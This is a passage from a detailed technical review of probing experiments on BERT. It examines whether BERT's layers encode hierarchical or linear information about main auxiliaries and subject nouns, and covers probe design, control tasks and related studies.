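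Theory supports this difference for classifiers of the same form as the probe. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (Zhang, Zou and Cao, 2024) proves that, when a linear classifier can separate the data perfectly, Adam tends towards the weights with the largest margin for a given size of the largest single weight. The margin is the score by which the classifier gets its hardest training example right. Earlier results cited in the paper show that gradient descent maximizes the margin for a given overall length of the weight vector. In the illustration, Adam's solution is equal weights, and gradient descent's is weights proportional to feature size.

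Adam's formula includes a tiny constant, 10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch, that eventually makes it behave like gradient descent. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) shows that the classifier takes far longer to change than the individual steps do, so a probe trained for one epoch should still be close to Adam's own solution. But that analysis assumes that every step uses all the training data. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) constructs datasets on which Adam, given one example at a time, ends up at the gradient-descent solution instead. Lin and colleagues don't report how many sentences they used per step, so "h against l" is only a rough description of their probes. Anyone repeating the test can train the probes with both Adam and gradient descent and check whether the answers agree.

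### What the illustration leaves out

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and the features in them can overlap. All auxiliaries also share whatever marks them as auxiliaries. The illustration omits this shared part because it adds the same amount to "can" and "will", although in BERT the amounts are only approximately equal.

The probe can also learn which features should lower a word's score. "Can" in "the cat will comfort the fish that can swim" has the label 0, so the probe may put a negative weight on features that mark a word as part of a relative clause, which would improve its accuracy on the test sentences. It may equally put a negative weight on late positions, which would reduce that accuracy.

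In the illustration, h and l are fixed, so accuracy jumps from 0% to 100% as h passes l. In BERT, their sizes would vary from sentence to sentence and might differ between the training and test sentences. Suppose h − l is normally distributed and the weights are equal, as under Adam. The probe is then right 50% of the time if the average of h − l is zero, 84% if the average is one standard deviation above zero, and 98% if it is two standard deviations above. So a probe that applies the same weights to every sentence can still have an intermediate accuracy.

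### Prominence

Both embeddings in the illustration contain both features. With h = 1 and l = 2, the probe scores 0%, but a probe trained on disambiguating sentences could score 100% by putting a positive weight on the first number and a negative weight on the second. The test therefore measures which feature is more prominent, not which one is present. Lin and colleagues similarly describe their aim as finding the information that BERT represents "most robustly and transparently".

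A probe that scores 100% still uses the linear feature. In the example with h = 2, a third of the total weight is on that feature. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved a more general result for probes that maximize the margin on frozen embeddings. Even if the intended feature is enough to classify every example, the probe also uses another feature if that feature is right on the hardest examples, because this widens the margin.

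In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested classifiers trained on similarly ambiguous data. They first trained small networks to report two facts about a string of 32 binary digits. The easy fact was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy fact accounted for far more of the variation in their internal vectors. They then trained new classifiers on those vectors, using labels that the two facts predicted equally well, and tested them on data where only one fact predicted the label. When both facts predicted the training labels well, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. So a network can compute a fact perfectly and still represent it too weakly for a later classifier to use.

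The same thing happens with probes trained without labels. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts containing film reviews. Methods meant to discover a language model's knowledge about the reviews then sorted the prompts by the added word, and were no better than chance at identifying positive reviews. Lin and colleagues' probe is trained with labels, which rule out features like these. But the labels don't distinguish the main auxiliary from the first auxiliary, so the probe still learns whichever is more prominent.

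A feature's prominence can be measured independently of whether the probe picks it, which avoids circularity in explaining the probe's choice by prominence. Lampinen and colleagues used the share of variation in the vectors that a feature explains. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how compactly the labels can be encoded given the embeddings, which reflects the effort a probe needs as well as its final accuracy. An experimenter could apply either measure to each feature separately, using disambiguating sentences, and check whether the probe follows the more prominent feature.

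### A larger probe

Adding a hidden layer lets a probe combine features in ways that a weighted sum cannot, so it might find a hierarchical feature that a simple probe misses. It could also make the probe favour more prominent features more strongly. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) trained models on artificial data with two predictive features and scaled one up to make it easier to extract. The bias towards the scaled-up feature was relatively small in linear models, larger in models with a nonlinear hidden layer, and larger still in deeper models.

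This differs from the illustration, in which a linear probe always follows the larger feature. The difference is probably because the features in Hermann and colleagues' data sometimes disagreed. From examples where they disagree, a linear model can learn how well each feature predicts the label and compensate for a small feature with a large weight. An ambiguous training set contains no such examples. Lampinen and colleagues, whose features also sometimes disagreed, found similar results for linear and nonlinear classifiers, so it is hard to predict how much a hidden layer would change the outcome here.

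A larger probe is also harder to interpret because it can learn more by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found that a probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units identified parts of speech hardly better than a linear probe (97.3% against 97.2%) but memorized arbitrary labels for words much better (92.8% against 71.2%).

### Stronger regularization

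Regularization adds a penalty for large weights to the loss. If the penalty is on the sum of the squared weights and training continues until the weights settle, Adam and gradient descent reach the same solution, because the penalized loss has a single lowest point. In the illustration, the weights in that solution are proportional to feature size, so with this penalty the Adam-trained probe in the last row of the optimizer table would switch from "can" to "will". Lin and colleagues mention no penalty.

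A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights favours a few large numbers over many small ones. In the same row, the probe would put all its weight on the number of size 3 and again pick "will". A known weakness of this penalty is that it selects arbitrarily among features that occur together, as *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) notes, citing work by Zou and Hastie. In an ambiguous training set, the hierarchical and linear features always occur together, so if they were equally strong, the probe could choose between them arbitrarily too.

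### Another random seed

A random seed determines the probe's starting weights and the order of the training sentences. By default, PyTorch draws the starting weights of a BERT-base probe at random from between about −0.036 and 0.036. Adam moves a weight by roughly 0.001 per step at this learning rate, so it can cancel even the largest starting value in about 40 steps, and one epoch has 1,250 steps of 32 sentences each. The starting weights should therefore matter little for features that vary in the training sentences. They could matter more for a feature that appears only in the test sentences, because training would do little to change its weight.

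Probes trained without labels can be much less stable than probes trained with them. In the experiment with "Banana" and "Shed", one of Farquhar and colleagues' methods sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word on many seeds but not on others, although only the probe's starting weights differed. A linear probe trained with labels is less prone to this because its loss has no separate local minima where training can get stuck.

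Lin and colleagues don't say how many seeds they used. Ten runs per layer would take little compute, because the stored embeddings can be reused and each probe is small. Some of the runs should also use newly generated sentences. If one feature is clearly more prominent, the runs will have similar accuracies. If the two are nearly equal, small differences in training can change which feature the probe relies on, reversing its answers on many sentences at once. An average of 50% might then come from five runs near 100% and five near 0%, so the report should include each run's accuracy as well as the average.

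## What the test found in BERT

Lin and colleagues ran the auxiliary and noun tests on BERT-base and BERT-large. They also tested how well a probe can recover a word's position from BERT-base's embeddings. They plotted each layer's accuracy but gave few exact numbers, so most results below are descriptions such as "near-perfect", with the layers they apply to.

| Test | BERT-base (12 layers) | BERT-large (24 layers) |
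|---|---|---|
| Main auxiliary | Near-perfect from layer 4 to layer 11 | Above 85% past layer 5 |
| Subject noun, compound | Near-perfect in later layers | Poor throughout, and worse than chance (50%) |
| Subject noun, possessive | Poor, with a slow rise towards later layers | Poor, with a slow rise towards later layers |
| Word position | Near-perfect in layers 1 to 3, then a sharp drop | Not tested |

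The first three rows give accuracy on the generalization set. The same probes were near-perfect on the development set, so they had learned the training sentences, and the low scores come from how they handled new kinds of sentence.

### Main auxiliaries

A probe on the pre-embeddings can use nothing better than the linear rule, so it should score close to 0%. Accuracy rose sharply over the first four layers. After four rounds of self-attention in BERT-base, "main auxiliary" was more prominent than "first auxiliary" in nearly every sentence.

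Almost all the errors picked the first auxiliary, such as "can" in "the cat that can meow will sleep". Lin and colleagues suggest that this is because parts of speech matter so much for predicting words that the probe never confuses an auxiliary with a noun or a verb. That doesn't explain why the probe so rarely picked a later auxiliary, such as "could" in "the cat that can swim will comfort the fish that could sleep". It probably learned to reject late auxiliaries from the training sentences, which had relative clauses on the object, and this left the first auxiliary as the only likely error. BERT-large scored 85%, so its probe followed the linear rule in most of the remaining 15% of sentences.

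Accuracy declined slowly in the last layers. Lin and colleagues think embeddings there become too abstract for a probe to recover details about single words, and that the best level of abstraction is about halfway up, near layer 6 of BERT-base and layer 12 of BERT-large. Another possible cause is BERT's training task. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), a survey of over 150 studies, describes the final layers as the most specialized for predicting missing words. A feature that doesn't help with that prediction could become less prominent there even if the embeddings don't become more abstract overall.

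### Subject nouns

BERT-base passed the compound test. Its accuracy rose early, as it had for auxiliaries, and didn't fall much in the last layers. BERT-large did worse than chance on the same sentences, which Lin and colleagues could not explain.

Lin and colleagues report that when BERT-large's probes erred, they consistently picked the object noun, which would be "ant" in "the queen bee can hurt the ant". The same probes had correctly rejected object nouns throughout the development set. The hierarchical answer is "bee" and the linear answer is "queen", so the low score is not evidence that BERT-large's embeddings favour the linear rule.

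The description of these errors must be incomplete if the test sentences were generated with equal odds for each option in the printed grammar. Half of them would have an intransitive verb, as in "the queen bee can sleep", and no object for the probe to pick. A probe whose only error was picking the main verb's object would score at least 50%, and BERT-large scored less. Either the generator produced more transitive verbs than intransitive ones, or the probe sometimes picked other wrong nouns, such as "ant" in "the queen bee near the ant can sleep". A count of wrong answers by type would show which.

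Both models did poorly on possessives like "the queen's bee can sting". Lin and colleagues suggest this may be because "'s" can also be short for "is". Accuracy rose gradually towards the later layers but stayed low.

The noun results are weaker evidence for hierarchical structure than the auxiliary results. The only success was BERT-base on compounds, where the test contained a vocabulary clue. BERT-base failed on possessives, which lack that clue. The clue can't have been enough by itself, because BERT-large also had it and still failed on compounds, but the compound test doesn't show how much it helped BERT-base.

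### Word position

The fourth test measures linear information directly. For each n from 2 to 9, a probe learned to pick the nth token of a sentence. Position 1 is always the marker that BERT adds before the first word, so n = 2 is the first word. Lin and colleagues used sentences of 10 to 30 tokens from the *Wall Street Journal* part of the Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-parsed text. They had 21,142 sentences for training, 3,017 for development and 2,999 for testing. They used a version of BERT that converts all text to lower case, so a capital letter couldn't reveal the first word.

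Lin and colleagues compared BERT's layers with two baselines. The first was the ordinary pre-embedding, which includes a vector for the token's position. The second omitted that vector, so the probe had to predict from the word alone. They expected the baselines to be upper and lower bounds on accuracy because BERT's layers can't add positional information that the input lacks. The pre-embeddings with the position vector were among the most accurate and those without it were the least accurate, with BERT-base's 12 layers in between.

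The probes on layers 1 to 3 were near-perfect at every position. From layer 4 on, accuracy fell sharply as n increased. According to Lin and colleagues, early positions were easier because few parts of speech can begin a sentence, so a probe can use a word's part of speech to guess whether it comes first. This helps much less with the eighth word. If so, the scores for small n overstate how much positional information the upper layers retain, and the scores for large n are the better measure.

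### From position to hierarchy

Lin and colleagues interpret the rising accuracy on main auxiliaries as evidence that the layers construct hierarchical information, and the falling accuracy on word position as evidence that they lose positional information or make it harder to read. Both changes happen in the first four layers of BERT-base. They conclude that BERT "phases out positional information in favor of hierarchical features", although at one point they add "possibly".

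The results support each of the two changes better than they support the link between them. Lin and colleagues ran the auxiliary probes on generated sentences about animals and the position probes on newspaper sentences. The two scores also measure different things. They trained and tested the position probes on the same kind of sentence, so a high score means that a simple probe can recover a word's position from its embedding. The auxiliary score depends instead on which of two features is more prominent.

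A loss of positional information could therefore raise the auxiliary score by itself. In the two-number illustration, the probe picks "will" when h, the size of the hierarchical feature, is larger than l, the size of the linear one. If l shrinks between layers 3 and 4 and h stays the same, accuracy rises even though the layer has added no hierarchical information. The embeddings must still contain some hierarchical feature, because a probe with neither feature would reach only about 50% accuracy. But the rise alone doesn't show whether h grew or l shrank.

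The timing also only loosely fits a trade-off between positional and hierarchical information. Auxiliary accuracy was already rising over the first layers, while the position probes were still near-perfect, so BERT evidently doesn't have to lose one to build the other. And the linear rule doesn't need exact positions. A probe can find the first auxiliary if the embeddings encode that "can" comes earlier than "will", and they could encode that without clearly distinguishing the seventh word from the eighth.

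A better comparison would use the same sentences throughout. An experimenter could train position probes on the generated sentences and extra auxiliary probes on disambiguating sentences, then check at each layer whether the hierarchical feature becomes easier to read or the linear feature just becomes harder to read.

### Comparisons on the same text

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, came closer to making such a comparison. They tested every layer of BERT-base on a standard set of tasks. They mostly used the embedding of the marker before the first word, because that embedding can collect information from the whole sentence. The table gives accuracy in percent for selected layers.

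| Task | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 93.9 | 96.2 | 94.2 | 88.4 | 80.1 | 69.5 |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | 63.6 | 71.5 | 71.3 | 83.3 | 83.1 | 76.5 |
| Whether two neighbouring words are in the wrong order | 50.3 | 64.9 | 74.4 | 82.9 | 87.0 | 86.4 |

Accuracy at predicting sentence length peaks at layer 3, like accuracy on the position test, but then declines gradually instead of dropping sharply at layer 4. The third row suggests that not all information about word order fades. Detecting swapped words requires sensitivity to order, and accuracy on this task rises from chance at layer 1 to 87% at layer 9, probably because a swap usually breaks the grammar, so detecting it requires information about both order and structure. The information that fades is the kind that comes from counting words, such as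 the length of a sentence or the index of a word.

Jawahar and colleagues also tested an untrained BERT with random weights. A probe on its last layer identified sentence length with 90.9% accuracy, against 69.5% for the trained model. Training, rather than passing through 12 layers alone, therefore causes the loss of information about length. This fits Lin and colleagues' idea that other information replaces it, but doesn't show that the new information is hierarchical.

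The most direct comparison in the paper uses a method called a tensor product decomposition network. It tries to reconstruct BERT's embedding of a sentence as a sum over its words, with each word tagged by its place in the sentence. The experimenter chooses what "place" means: a count from the left, a count from the right, or a location in the parse tree, for example. The scheme with the smallest error is the best description of how the layer arranges words. These are the errors, multiplied by 1,000:

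| Scheme | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count from the left | 0.5 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 5.8 | 8.7 | 28.4 | 30.5 |
| Count from the right | 0.4 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 6.0 | 9.9 | 33.7 | 33.9 |
| Parse tree | 0.5 | 1.1 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 8.1 | 24.9 | 27.8 |
| Random tree | 0.5 | 1.1 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 9.9 | 33.8 | 34.0 |

Counting fits best through layer 4, and the parse tree fits best from layer 5 to the last layer. Random trees fit worse than the parse tree in the upper layers, so its advantage there doesn't come merely from being a tree. These results support the shift that Lin and colleagues described and place it at nearly the same depth, and here the linear and hierarchical schemes are compared on identical sentences. But from layer 5 on, the parse tree's error is only 5 to 15% below that of counting from the left, and Rogers and colleagues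 also caution that the differences are very small.

### What happens to position

Later work also suggests that positional information becomes harder to read in BERT's upper layers, but that some of it remains. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) cites the loss after layer 3, but could still match most embeddings to their input tokens at every layer. BERT must therefore distinguish tokens in other ways. *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (2021) found that full stops and the marker after the last word partly retain positional information in the upper layers. The position test would have missed most of this, since it covered only the first nine tokens of each sentence.

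A newer experiment suggests another reason for the loss. Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026), in *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, trained six-layer models similar to BERT. In the model that adds position vectors to its input as BERT does, a linear probe predicted a token's position with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.99 in the first layer, 0.82 in the fifth and only 0.24 in the last. They also trained two versions of a model that keeps position in a separate part of each embedding. Position became much harder to read in the last layer only in the version that used that part to predict missing words. So the training task can reduce positional information at the end of a network, whether or not hierarchical information needs the space.

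This can't be the whole explanation for BERT-base, where the drop begins at layer 4 of 12. The two measurements also differ in precision. Lequeu and colleagues used texts of 512 tokens, for which an R² of 0.99 still corresponds to a typical error of about 15 tokens, whereas Lin and colleagues' probes had to find the exact token. An embedding can therefore fail Lin and colleagues' test and still encode the token's approximate position in a long text.

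### The layer pattern in other studies

Rogers and colleagues report wide agreement that syntactic information is most prominent in BERT's middle layers. They cite Hewitt and Manning, who reconstructed parse trees most successfully from layers 6 to 9 of BERT-base and 14 to 19 of BERT-large, and Goldberg, who found the best subject-verb agreement around layers 8 and 9. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found a similar pattern in a Dutch and a multilingual BERT, where information peaked in layers 5 to 9 and then decreased.

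By these standards, layer 4 is early for near-perfect accuracy on main auxiliaries. This is probably partly because the generated sentences have a small vocabulary and only one level of nesting. Accuracy then stays near-perfect through layer 11, so it can't show where in that range the feature is strongest.

In Jawahar and colleagues' test of subject–verb agreement, accuracy peaked at later layers on harder sentences. Their classifier read the embedding of a masked verb and predicted whether the verb should be singular or plural. With no misleading noun between subject and verb, accuracy was already 90.9% at layer 1. With one such noun, as in "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", it was 40.4% at layer 1 and peaked at 75.7% at layer 8. With four, it rose from 20% to a peak of 48.9% at layer 9. Scores well below 50% in the lower layers mean that the classifier usually predicted the number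 of the misleading nouns instead of the subject's. The auxiliary test showed the same reversal, but here it occurs in natural sentences and several layers later.

*Derivational Probing* (2025) examined small phrases separately from the overall structure of the clause. In both BERT-base and BERT-large, links within phrases such as "the concert" became readable in lower layers than links between the main verb and its direct dependents. Because the two models behaved alike, BERT-large's failure on compounds looks more like a peculiarity of that test than a general weakness in its grammar. The study left out sentences with relative clauses, so it doesn't show how either model separates "can" from "will" in the auxiliary test.

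Not every study places syntax in the middle layers. Rogers and colleagues describe conflicting results for short phrases. Jawahar and colleagues found them most readable in the lower layers, while Liu and colleagues found the middle layers best for the same kind of task. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) placed basic syntax earlier in the network than meaning, in both sizes of BERT. These studies used different tasks and probes, which alone can change which layer scores highest. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) found that two related grammatical contrasts did not peak at the same layer in any of its 13 models, and for that reason calls reporting only the best layer "opportunistic". This is another reason not to read much into the exact layer at which Lin and colleagues' curves rise or fall.

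Later research supports the broad pattern better than it supports any exact layer number. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on syntax in language models. Among the 56 probing studies that reported where syntactic information was strongest, the middle layers were the most common answer. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) likewise found that probes for parse trees typically did best there. But Graichen and colleagues point out that these studies usually describe syntax as stronger in the middle layers, not exclusive to them, and that the change across layers is gradual. Saying that BERT switches from positional to hierarchical encoding at layer 4 therefore overstates how abrupt the change is.

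### Replications

Lin and colleagues published their code, but there seems to be no published replication of their probing tests and no later study that reuses the code for them. The most similar work is a 2019 study of multilingual BERT, which classified auxiliaries one at a time from the final layer and is too different to confirm the layer curves. Other work independently supports the general pattern, including the reversal on main auxiliaries, but the near-perfect score on compounds and BERT-large's failure on them come only from this paper. Both results would be easy to check, since the models are still available and each probe has at most 1,025 adjustable parameters.

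## Controls to run beside the test

A few extra runs would settle several questions that these results leave open. Most change one thing about the test, such as the vectors or the labels, so that the score would show whether a particular alternative explanation is correct. Lin and colleagues ran some of these runs in 2019.

| Control | Explanation it can rule out | Worrying result | Run in 2019? |
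|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the input vectors | A word and its position are enough to pass | A score well above 0% | Yes |
| Probe on a BERT with random weights | The network's design is enough, without training | A score close to the trained BERT's | No |
| Arbitrary labels (a control task) | The probe passes by memorizing | Accuracy about as high as on the real labels | No |
| Probe trained on disambiguating sentences | No simple probe could pass | A score well below 100% | No |
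| Chance level worked out per sentence | The probe is guessing among the candidates | A test score close to that level | Only a flat 50% |
| Several random seeds | The score is an accident of one run | Runs that disagree | Not reported |
| Errors counted by word chosen | A low score comes from something other than the linear rule | Many errors that are not the distractor | Described, without counts |

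### Input vectors and random weights

A probe on the pre-embeddings should fail the auxiliary test, but it may pass the compound test, because the absence of "queen" from the training sentences could lead it to pick "bee" in "queen bee". Its score on compounds shows how much that vocabulary clue helps, and only improvement over that score in later layers can be evidence of structure.

A BERT with random weights has the usual layers and attention heads but no training. Its attention still mixes other words into each vector, so the probe's input contains more than a word's identity and position. If a probe on this network passed the auxiliary test, its success would not depend on BERT's training text.

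Untrained networks can do surprisingly well in ordinary probing tests. In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) compared trained and random BERTs on 17 datasets and found that much of the random network's success came from repeated words. On one part-of-speech dataset, their figures imply that a probe with a hidden layer scored about 97% on the trained BERT and 83% on the random one. When they removed the test items that a program could label by looking up the word in the training data, the scores fell to 84% and 49%, respectively.

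The gap between the trained and random BERT stayed small on a task closer to phrase structure, where the task was to predict whether two words are grammatically linked. Even after the filtering, a linear probe scored 64% on the trained BERT and 63% on the random one. The probe received the average of the two words' embeddings, from which a linear probe can only add up a separate score for each word and can't capture whether the two belong together. The result therefore probably reflects a badly matched probe more than a lack of syntax in BERT. A probe with a hidden layer scored 87% on the trained BERT and 80% on the random one.

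### Arbitrary labels

A few months after *Open Sesame* appeared, Hewitt and Liang proposed a check on the probe itself. In a control task, the experimenter draws a random label for every word in the vocabulary, and the word keeps that label wherever it occurs. "Run" might always count as an adjective and "the" as a verb. Grammar doesn't predict these labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing words. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

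selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang worked with ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT. These are the results of a linear probe for parts of speech, in percent:

| Vectors | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer on ELMo's input vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
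| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Probes on ELMo's second layer are barely more accurate than probes on an untrained layer and slightly less accurate than probes on the first layer. But they are the worst at memorizing words, so more of their accuracy must come from something other than memorization. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer are slightly more accurate because word identity is easier to read there.

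Selectivity also depends on the probe. On ELMo's first layer, it fell to 4.5 when the probe's hidden layer had 1,000 units, and shrinking that hidden layer to 10 units raised it to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, a popular way to restrain a probe by randomly switching off some of its inputs and units, didn't reliably raise selectivity.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks because they give a word like "love" only one label, though it is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. The best model for such a task memorizes the labels, which makes the task unlike language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method scored 74% on the control task and looked the least selective by this measure, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels can only come from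 the probe.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* offers its measure as an alternative that doesn't require tuning the probe. Ray Choudhury and Kalra respond that an ordinary probe is often enough once memorizable items are removed from the test set. Control tasks are still in use, and *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) applies them to several syntactic probes, averaging the task and control accuracies over seeds before subtracting one from the other.

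For the main-auxiliary test, the original version would be nearly useless. A linear probe can fit any labelling of the vocabulary's 73 words in BERT-base's 768-dimensional embedding space, unless some of the word vectors are exact linear combinations of others. Wherever word identity is easy to read from the embeddings, control accuracy would therefore be near 100% and selectivity near zero, whether or not the embeddings encode phrase structure. Memorizing words doesn't help on the generalization set anyway.

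Position is the more dangerous shortcut, and a control task can target it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which probes models' step-by-step reasoning, gives all the vectors at one position the same random label. A second control shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position, so that only position can help predict the label. On BERT, the first control would resemble Lin and colleagues' position test but use the same sentences as the auxiliary test.

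An experimenter can also swap whole sequences of labels between sentences. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did this ten times on each of three trained copies of a model. Control probes should score about as well as guessing, and on one task, where guessing gives 50%, they averaged between 49.8% and 50.2% while the real probes scored almost 100%.

### A ceiling and the right chance level

Training a second probe on disambiguating sentences and testing it on the same generalization set would show how well a simple probe could do. If it scores 99% at a layer where the ordinary probe scores 20%, the layer contains a usable hierarchical feature, but the ordinary probe picked up a more prominent one. If the second probe fails too, the ordinary probe's failure doesn't show which feature is more prominent. This would be the most useful extra run for BERT-large on compounds.

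The ceiling needs its own baseline, because a probe trained on disambiguating sentences also learns about word positions. In two of the three kinds of relative clause in the published grammar, the embedded auxiliary is the fourth word of the test sentence, as in "the cat that can swim will sleep". The main auxiliary is never the fourth word. A probe on the pre-embeddings can do much better than guessing by learning to reject auxiliaries in that position, without any information about clauses. Only the part of the ceiling above this probe's score comes from BERT's layers.

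The usual chance level of 50% assumes two candidates per sentence. "The cat that can swim will comfort the fish that could sleep" has three. If sentence i has kᵢ candidates, then over N sentences:

chance = (1/N) Σ 1/kᵢ

If every option in the grammar is equally likely, a sixth of the test sentences for the main auxiliary have three auxiliaries and the rest have two. Chance is then 47%, so the correction is small. It matters much more for nouns, because a sentence like "the queen bee near the ant can hurt the dog" has four nouns. If each sentence also has exactly one compound, guessing among all the nouns is right only 33% of the time.

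This changes how BERT-large's failure on compounds should be interpreted. The 50% chance level that Lin and colleagues used is right for a probe that chooses only between "queen" and "bee". But when BERT-large's probes were wrong, they picked object nouns, so they weren't choosing only between those two words, and a score of 40% would be better than guessing. With 10,000 test sentences, the sampling error is only about half a percentage point, so using the wrong chance level can distort the conclusion far more than sampling error does.

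### Seeds and errors

Ray Choudhury and Kalra ran each probe three times, and the runs came within 0.1% of their average. That is reassuring only for tests where the training labels determine the answer. When the training set is ambiguous, runs can differ much more, and three may be too few to show that they disagree. Changing the probe's seed also leaves BERT unchanged, so showing that a result holds for BERTs in general would take several separately trained copies.

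To analyze errors, it is enough to report how often the probe at each layer picks each of four options: the correct word, the distractor, another word of the same class, or anything else. A probe that picks the correct word 40% of the time and the distractor 60% of the time is mostly following the linear rule. If it still scores 40% but picks the distractor only 10% of the time, it is following some rule that the experimenter hasn't thought of.

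### A version for ordinary text

The controls so far assume generated sentences, in which the experimenter knows what both rules pick. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2021), in *Test Harder than You Train*, devised a version for ordinary annotated text. It has four steps:

1. Choose a scoring function m that gives every example e a difficulty, such as the length of its sentence.
2. Choose two cut-offs. Examples with m(e) < m₁ form the easy set, and those with m(e) > m₂ form the hard set.
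3. Train one probe on the easy set and test it on the hard set.
4. Train a control probe on all the training examples and test it on the same hard set.

The control estimates how well a probe can do on the hard set. If the control does well and the probe trained on easy examples does badly, that probe has failed to generalize to hard examples. If both do badly, the difficulty of the hard set explains the low scores.

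Kunz and Kuhlmann used BERT-base and two samples of 1,000 sentences from a collection of English web text, one for training and one for testing. Their probe had a hidden layer of 64 units, and they averaged the results over ten random seeds. One task was part-of-speech tagging. The other was predicting the grammatical relation, such as subject or object, between two linked words. Standard accuracy in the table is the probe's accuracy when it is trained and tested on everything.

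| Difficulty criterion | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Tagging | Easy-trained probe mostly 1–2 points below the control, never more than 3 |
| Sentence length | Relations | Up to 8 points below standard accuracy |
| Distance between the linked words (arc length) | Relations | At most 46%; with a milder split at most 62%, where the control reaches up to 85% |
| Whether a word has its most frequent tag | Tagging | 23–42 points below standard accuracy; control 11–35 points below |
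| How rare the tag is for that word | Tagging | Smaller gap to the control than with the most frequent tag |
| How slowly probes learn the example | Both | Largest gap of all between the easy-trained probe and the control |
| How high the example's loss is | Both | Lowest control scores; easy-trained tagging collapses in layers 6–8 |

For sentence length, easy sentences had fewer than 17 words and hard sentences had more than 29. The small effect makes sense, since long sentences contain many easy words. Kunz and Kuhlmann consider the last two criteria hard to interpret. They also consider the loss criterion partly circular, because it fills the hard set with examples that probes get wrong.

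They found arc length to be one of the two most informative. In the strict split, the probe trained only on neighbouring words and was tested on words at least five apart. It may have failed partly because some labels were missing from its training set. In "cats and dogs", the relation between the two nouns spans two words, so a training set of neighbours would almost never include it. The milder split also included words two apart in training, which may explain some of the rise from 46% to 62%. The remaining gap to the control still suggests that the probe learned something tied to short distances. The loss of accuracy with distance that Diego-Simón and colleagues measured also occurs in Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B.

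### Difficulty and disagreement

In the auxiliary test, the score and the errors can point to one of two known rules, but a split by difficulty doesn't compare two specific rules. If a probe scores 62% on a split by arc length, it might have relied on word order, on particular words, or on a sound grammatical feature that gets weaker with distance. A high score is also harder to interpret, because a shortcut that works equally well on easy and hard examples would produce one too.

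The most-frequent-tag criterion is an exception because it is based on a definite rule, "give each word its usual tag," which is right on every easy example and wrong on every hard one. The easy and hard examples therefore correspond to an ambiguous training set and a generalization set, but with real sentences. The results also resemble those of the auxiliary test, with accuracy very low in BERT's first layers and much higher in later ones. Kunz and Kuhlmann interpret this as a shift from information about particular words to information that generalizes better.

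The choice of split matters because some large changes in the text hardly affect syntax probes. In *Dive into the Chasm*, Waldis, Hou and Gurevych (2024) trained probes on arguments about some topics, such as gun control, and tested them on arguments about others. Compared with a split that mixed the topics, BERT's part-of-speech scores fell by only one point out of 100, while its scores for judging whether an argument was for or against something fell by 14.

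*H-Probes* (2026) uses a split much closer to the question of hierarchy. It trains probes on trees one or two levels deep, tests them on trees three or four levels deep, and concludes that the probes track real hierarchical structure. Such a split can detect a probe that has memorized shallow trees, but an experimenter would still have to work out what each rival rule predicts for the deeper trees.

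### Methods without a trained classifier

Representational similarity analysis, a technique from neuroscience, also avoids the probe's biases, because it uses no probe. It compares the distances among one set of vectors with the distances among another. Lepori and McCoy (2020), in *Picking BERT's Brain*, used it to find which noun most affects BERT's embedding of a verb. Their sentences included "the doctors by the cars are ugly", where "doctors" is the subject and "cars" is closer to the verb.

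1. Take the final-layer BERT-base embedding of "is" or "are" from each of 200 sentences.
2. For every pair of sentences, compute how different the two embeddings are. This gives 19,900 numbers.
3. Build an artificial vector for each sentence by joining a ready-made vector for the verb to one for its subject, and compute the same 19,900 differences.
4. Correlate the two lists by rank. A higher correlation means that BERT's embeddings are arranged more like the artificial ones.
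5. Repeat with the other noun in place of the subject, and with a random noun that isn't in the sentence. Do all of this for 100 samples of sentences.

They ran the same analysis on pronouns, comparing the noun that the pronoun refers to with the other noun in the sentence.

| Embedding | Grammatically linked noun | Other noun | Random noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb, after a phrase like "by the cars" | 0.524 | 0.478 | 0.440 |
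| Verb, after a relative clause | 0.667 | 0.651 | 0.600 |
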